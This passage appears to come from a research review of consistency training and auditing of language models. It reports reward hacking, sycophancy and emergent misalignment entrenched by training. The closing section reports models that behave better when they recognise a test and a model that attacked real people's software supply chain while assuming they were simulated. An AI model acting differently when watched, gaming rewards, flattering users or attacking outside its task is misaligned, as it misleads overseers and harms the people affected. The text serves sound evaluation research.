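Training also left intact the mechanism that carries cues to the answer, which Gupta and colleagues had previously traced to a few attention heads. Resetting those heads after training to their values for the plain question corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that cues still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. The training methods seem to have weakened the signal from cues in the trained position without removing the mechanism, so cues elsewhere can still affect the answer through it.

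### When the fault is in the plain answer

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the plain version in each pair. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained open models to have a known fault, applied consistency training and measured the fault again.

The models studied had four kinds of fault. Reward-hacking models exploited flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. Models with emergent misalignment had learned to behave harmfully in general from narrow examples, such as risky financial advice. Others relied on spurious correlations, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating. Sycophantic models, trained to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, also confirmed wrong ones.

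The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Text matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs with activation matching. It fell in 7 of the 20 with text matching, so the average increase under that method could be due to chance. Africa and Mani also tested five methods that train a model on its own answers after selecting or revising them, for example by choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the 174 runs.

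Text matching can strengthen a fault because it pulls the model's behaviour on cued prompts towards its behaviour on plain ones. If a model is at fault in 5 per cent of plain cases and 40 per cent of cued ones, training pulls the 40 down towards 5. But if it is at fault in 80 per cent of plain cases and 60 per cent of cued ones, training pulls the 60 up towards 80. When the fault is equally common in both, there is no difference to correct, and training on the stored answers gives the model more practice at the fault.

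Africa and Mani think sycophancy grew because it was stable in this way, while reward hacking took different forms from case to case. They support this by comparing answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence, since it compares two models rather than one model's answers to varied prompts. It is also odd that answers to the plain prompts were sycophantic, because a bare request to find a greatest common divisor contains no opinion to agree with. Africa and Mani report that these answers were often sycophantic anyway, and that sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise.

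Some of the improvement on other faults may have little to do with consistency. When Africa and Mani retrained models on their own answers with no pairing or selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy barely changed. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check by training on the plain questions alone. This reduced how often Gemma followed the trained cue by about two thirds as much as text matching did, but it made cue following worse in Llama.

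The sycophancy result is compatible with that of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered plain questions without flattery. In Africa and Mani's data, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in versions already trained as chat assistants. The risk is therefore greatest when developers apply consistency training early, before other training has reduced sycophancy.

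The choice of what to match can also reverse the result. Gautam and colleagues studied a Gemma model whose replies began to sound distressed when a user kept rejecting its work. Text matching nearly eliminated these replies, while all three methods that matched the model's internal states made them more common than before training.

### Better pairs, varied positions and pairs that should differ

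Developers could respond to these results by choosing better pairs. Irpan and colleagues did this for jailbreaks by keeping only pairs where the model had refused the plain request. Filtering reduces the risk of reinforcing a fault, but somebody has to know which answers to the plain requests are good. The method then loses part of its main advantage, which was that it needs no answer key.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make text matching more selective by changing its targets. One version shifted the targets towards the cue, as if the user were right 80 per cent of the time. Another used the answer key to keep correct targets, fix wrong ones when the cue was right, and drop the rest. The table shows the fall in cue following for Gemma, in percentage points, over all four positions.

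| Training targets | Wrong cues | Right cues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's plain answers | 30 | 38 |
| Shifted towards the cue | 19 | 28 |
| Checked against the answer key | 23 | 24 |

A selective method would show a large fall for wrong cues (first column) and a small fall for right ones (second column). The researchers counted a method as selective if the fall for right cues was at most half the fall for wrong ones. Neither version came close, and both mostly weakened the effect of right and wrong cues alike.

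Varying the cue's position helped more. When the training cues appeared in all four places, text matching also worked on cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, its effect on cues before the question halved, and the trained models were no better at recognising when a cue was right. Varied positions widen the set of prompts in which the model ignores the user, so they fix the gap in coverage but not the excess invariance.

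That problem calls for pairs whose answers should differ. Pres and colleagues' framework allows for these. Besides invariance, where a change to the input must leave the answer alone, it covers equivariance, where a change to the input must change the answer in a specified way:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

Adding "I believe it's safe" to the ibuprofen question should leave the caution in the answer unchanged, while adding "I have kidney disease" should make the warning firmer. Both remarks describe the sender and come before the question, so a model trained only to ignore remarks like the first might learn to skip whatever comes before the question. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models could learn to ignore too much.

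Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can work. Adding harmless look-alikes to refusal training improved a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the cue was right half the time and training rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right. But this method rewards correct answers rather than consistency itself, and like the filtered pairs, it requires knowing the answers. Someone also has to decide how each change to the input should affect the response, which is as hard as writing a contrast set.

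### From small models to large ones

Gupta and colleagues used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, although text matching and rate matching were designed for models that reason before answering. A stronger model can work out for itself whether the user is right, and it needs correct hints less often. The percentages in these tables are therefore poor estimates for a leading chatbot.

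A model of any size can satisfy all four objectives by ignoring the cue, so the incentive behind these effects doesn't depend on size. Gupta and colleagues cite one result from larger models. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, trained on targets equivalent to those of text matching, became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the right answer. It is therefore reasonable to expect large models to make less use of right cues too, though how much less is unknown. There is less support for expecting the position effect in large models, since it varied between methods even in the small ones.

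The entrenchment results are the hardest to extrapolate. When Africa and Mani tried their five answer-selection methods on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased, the opposite of what happened in the smaller models. They ran each of these experiments only once, so the reversal may not replicate. Until someone repeats them, a fall in reward hacking at 8 billion parameters is weak evidence that the same training would reduce it in a much larger model.

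## What can an audit say about inputs it did not try?

A behavioural audit runs a model on a limited set of prompts and draws conclusions about prompts that nobody ran. To justify this, auditors can use a distance to argue that the untried prompts are close to tried ones, or they can use a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each prompt turning up. If they draw prompts at random from a distribution, they can use statistics to put an upper bound on how common failures are in the rest of it, without having to decide which prompts resemble each other.

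### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts from some source. If an auditor draws 1,000 of them independently, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^1000.

This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3 per cent. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. If the model then has ten million conversations, each as risky as one test prompt, up to 30,000 of them could go wrong. To bring that limit down to 30, the auditor would need a million prompts without a failure.

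The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the auditor instead wrote 20 questions and reworded each one 50 times, the model might treat all 50 versions of a question alike. The audit would then contain only 20 independent observations, and the limit would be 14 per cent.

The limit also applies only to prompts from the source the auditor used. Suppose a model gets half of all questions about combining medicines wrong and everything else right. If one prompt in 1,000 from the auditor's source is about combining medicines, the overall failure rate is 0.05 per cent, and the audit has a 61 per cent chance of finding no failures. In a pharmacy's app, where such questions might make up 5 per cent of prompts, the same model would fail 2.5 per cent of the time, which is eight times the limit even though the auditor calculated it correctly.

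An audit can draw its prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply. Developers can then publish the failure rates they expect and compare them with the actual rates after release. The method is weakest when the model uses tools such as a file system or a website, because a faithful test has to recreate the state those tools were in. The openings also come from conversations with an older model. If the new one is better at medicine, for example, people may bring it harder medical questions.

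### Is the difference larger than chance?

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether one particular change to a prompt affects the replies more than they already vary between runs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test for this, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It works on whole replies of any length and needs no access to the model's internals.

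Here is a small example with the original ibuprofen question and the Advil version.

1. **Collect replies.** The auditor runs each question four times. All four replies to the original advise caution, but only one of the four replies to the Advil version does.
2. **Score the similarity of pairs.** Suppose two replies score 0.9 if they agree about caution and 0.5 if they don't. The six pairs of replies to the original all score 0.9. There are 16 pairs with one reply from each question, and 4 of them score 0.9 and 12 score 0.5, an average of 0.6.
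3. **Measure the gap.** The difference between the two averages is 0.3.
4. **Find out how often chance would produce that gap.** The auditor mixes the eight replies and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways, all equally likely if the wording makes no difference. Only 5 of them give a gap of at least 0.3, so the p-value is 5/70, or about 0.07.

This result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although three of the four people who asked about Advil would have missed the warning. If the fourth reply had also left it out, the p-value would have been 2/70, or about 0.03. With so few replies, the test can easily miss a large effect, so "no significant change" is weak evidence of robustness.

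In practice, Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the replies' embeddings, and they compare the whole distributions of scores instead of the averages used in the example. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical. With more replies than in the example, there are too many ways to divide them to try them all, so a program tries a random sample.

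An auditor who tests several changes needs a stricter threshold for each test. With eight independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third if none of the changes has any effect. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which makes real effects harder to detect unless the auditor collects more replies.

They tried the method on a health question by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the replies unchanged, and four others, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. GPT-4 roughly fitted this pattern. Its replies did not change significantly for any medical role, but they did for two of the others. Gemma-2-9B did the opposite, and its replies changed significantly for three medical roles and none of the others.

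Those results came from one encoder, OpenAI's Ada. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other encoders. The table shows the size of the change for some of the roles, with significant changes in bold.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | **0.07** | **0.07** | **0.03** |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | **0.09** | **0.08** | **0.05** |
| Comedian | 0.24 | **0.36** | **0.31** | **0.23** |
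| Robot from the future | **0.26** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0.05** |
| Child | **0.33** | **0.48** | **0.41** | **0.35** |

The model passes as robust to "Act as a doctor" when Ada is the encoder. It fails with each of the other encoders, and two of them show a bigger change for the doctor prompt than for the robot prompt. The statistics are sound in each case, but they apply only to differences that the encoder detects. The choice of encoder can therefore determine whether the model passes, as with the cosine cutoffs discussed earlier.

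A statistically significant change may also be too small to matter, as Xia found with patients' registers, so an auditor has to read some of the replies to find out what changed.

Prompt length matters too. When Rauba and colleagues put the eight roles before prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none had a significant effect. An audit that uses long hospital records could therefore find no effect from a change that has a clear effect on short questions.

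### When only a name changes

Many audits for discrimination give a model two copies of the same case and change only the person's name or group. In a second experiment, Rauba and colleagues combined this design with changes that should affect the model's advice. They described a patient, such as a 70-year-old smoker called John with a certain blood pressure and cholesterol level, and asked for advice based on the heart-disease guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

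The researchers then made two kinds of change. Control changes, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while target changes, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, should alter it. They ran the statistical test on each change and calculated how often it detected a difference. A good model has a low rate for control changes and a high rate for target changes, so one experiment tests for both excess sensitivity and excess invariance. Which model was best depended on the auditor's limit on false alarms. Phi-3 did best at 1 per cent and Mistral-7B at 5 per cent.

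None of the four views of nearness explains why the name should make no difference. "John" and "David" are one word apart, but so are "with" and "without". The two prompts don't mean the same thing either, because they are about different people. Auditors expect the same advice because they think it would be unfair for a name to affect somebody's treatment. That is a moral judgement about which differences should count, and it can't be replaced by measuring the texts.

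The judgement also needs medical knowledge. The sample prompts give John's ethnicity as Chinese but never state his sex, which affects the risk of heart disease. Changing "John" to "David" doesn't change the medical facts, but changing it to "Mary" suggests a different sex, so different advice could be correct. An auditor testing the effect of the name alone should state the patient's sex in both copies. Ethnicity is harder to judge. One of the paper's sample replies mentions that some populations have a higher risk of certain heart conditions, which may be useful to the patient, but assuming what the patient eats based on ethnicity would probably be stereotyping.

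The test detects that the replies differ, but not which group gets the worse ones. To find that out, an auditor can count how often each group gets the better reply. Suppose a model reads 100 cases twice, once with a name typical of one group and once with a name typical of another, and in 20 cases recommends treatment for only one of the two patients. If each group gets the recommendation in 10 of these, there is no sign of favouritism, and sampling noise could explain all 20 differences. If one group gets it in 18, noise is a poor explanation, because noise should favour both groups equally often and would produce a split at least this uneven in only about one in 2,500 audits. The auditor should also use several names per group, since a model may respond to something else about a particular name, such as the age it suggests.

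### Measuring the probability of a rare response

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If a model fails on one in 10,000 prompts, an auditor who runs 1,000 will probably see no failures. Searching directly for bad prompts finds more failures, but the auditor no longer knows how likely they were. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called RareTrap, which searches for severe cases while tracking their probability.

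They studied two faults that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and replies that repeat themselves almost completely. To define a distribution over prompts, they used the token embeddings of a small model, usually Qwen3-0.6B. A program draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space. The formula centres the points on the average token and spreads them along the directions in which real tokens vary. The program then replaces each point with the nearest token to form a 40-token prompt. This gives every possible prompt a definite probability, although nobody has to calculate it.

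The search works in stages. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it went like this:

- The program ran 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 1,425 tokens.
- It kept the 100 prompts that produced them and made small random changes to the numbers behind each one. It accepted a new prompt only if the reply again had at least 1,425 tokens, and continued until it had 1,000 prompts in this group.
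- In the new group, 18.2 per cent of replies reached 20,000 tokens. Since the group represents a tenth of the original distribution, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.82 per cent.

If too few replies reach the target, the program keeps the longest tenth and repeats the procedure, multiplying by another 0.1 each time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting, the program needed four groups and 3,700 prompts to estimate a probability of 0.034 per cent. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate.

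All ten open models and both commercial ones, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced replies of 20,000 tokens. With Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, the probability for the open models ranged from 0.13 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning. The table shows how much the probability changed for some of these models when the prompts came from their own embeddings.

| Model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
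|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Eshra and colleagues stress that these percentages do not estimate how often users see the fault. The prompts are unreadable strings that mix characters from several scripts and contain no clear request, and few users will ever trigger the fault this way. The fault is still real, because many models wrote that they should ask for clarification or stop but then carried on for thousands of tokens.

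The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per cent, about 40 times the estimate for Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts, so Sonnet's low figure may reflect the filter as much as the model. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, and the user would have received no text.

### What the embedding geometry assumes

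One of the two places where embedding geometry affects RareTrap is the distribution itself. A token's probability depends on how much of the space lies closer to it than to any other token, not on how often people use it. Each token also has the same probability at every position in the prompt, unlike words in a sentence. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the formula for these probabilities with one that ignores the arrangement of the embeddings, the median reply from Nemotron Nano 9B dropped from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens. The model was the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of prompts.

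The search also relies on geometry. Small changes to the random numbers tend to leave many of the 40 tokens in place, and the search makes progress only if prompts that share tokens tend to get replies of similar length. This seems to have held, since the median length for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 323 tokens in the first group to 3,240 in the second. But the estimates are sensitive to the settings. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, the estimate was 1.3 per cent with 400 random numbers per prompt and 0.33 per cent with 200. With 100, the search ended without an estimate.

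The researchers compared the method with plain random sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed. They make no claim about how accurate the estimates are for much rarer events. Such figures are probably most useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Eshra and colleagues tested two of the open models with two different outside embeddings. For both faults, the same model did worse with both embeddings, although the size of the difference changed a lot.

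The RareTrap paper contrasts its method with deployment simulation, which it credits to OpenAI. Simulation uses realistic prompts but loses precision when failures are very rare, whereas RareTrap can measure rare failures but only for prompts that hardly anyone would write. An auditor who wants the rate of a rare failure in real use needs a realistic distribution and an efficient search, and neither method provides both.

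### Searching for failures and mapping them

Other auditors look for examples of bad behaviour instead of estimating its probability. In an automated audit, one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the tested model's replies. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) improves the search by letting the auditing model learn from its earlier attempts and by shifting the tested model's word choices towards the target behaviour. To keep the replies plausible, it excludes words that the tested model would almost never choose by itself. Across four small open models and eight behaviours, this method elicited more of the target behaviour than the ordinary audit in 30 of 32 combinations.

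Such examples show what can go wrong, and developers can use them for training. The examples don't show how often it goes wrong, because the search influences both sides of the conversation.

Another approach, used in *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), is to place prompts on a grid by how indirectly they make a request and how much authority the sender claims. A language model scores each prompt on both. A program then rewrites prompts to fill as many cells as it can, and keeps the prompt that drew the most harmful reply in each cell. For one older open model, nearly every filled cell contained a harmful reply, while for another model the cells with harmful replies formed scattered patches.

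Such a map is not a reliable guide to an untried prompt's risk, because its two axes leave out most of what affects that risk. A direct request for a bomb recipe and a direct request for a cake recipe can fall into the same cell. Munshi and colleagues state explicitly that distance on the map does not measure how many edits separate two prompts. Each cell also records the worst reply the search found, so it is a poor indication of how the model treats a typical prompt there. The map is more useful for showing which combinations of indirectness and authority nobody has tested yet.

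### When the model recognises a test

All these methods assume that the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that this may be false because a model that recognises a safety test might hide its abilities or appear better behaved than it is. A prompt can therefore be close to real use by every measure an auditor has, but not for the model, if a detail such as an implausible company name reveals that it is a test.

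Recent models very often consider that they might be in an evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published a report in December 2026 on how easy they are to oversee, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in an earlier set of audits, though different tests may give different rates.

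A model can consider that a prompt might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic looked for such changes in behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states during the company's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's method linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

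A more direct test is to change only the model's evidence that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut that the model was not supposed to take, and added an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The line might also work as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome. A control line that discourages shortcuts without mentioning a benchmark would help to separate the two explanations.

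Suppose the model takes the shortcut in 7 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests and 34 per cent of all others. If it recognises 90 per cent of an auditor's tasks as tests but suspects a test in only 10 per cent of users' tasks, the auditor will measure a rate of 9.7 per cent, while the rate in users' tasks will be 31.3 per cent. Running more tasks of the same kind would only measure the 9.7 per cent more precisely.

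Evaluators have already run into this problem. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes a test by Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work. AISI found that two later Claude models never spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated.

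Using openings from real conversations should remove many of the clues that a model is being tested, although a badly reconstructed tool could still reveal the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. With that access, evaluators can alter the internal states that represent being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

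Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is much weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.
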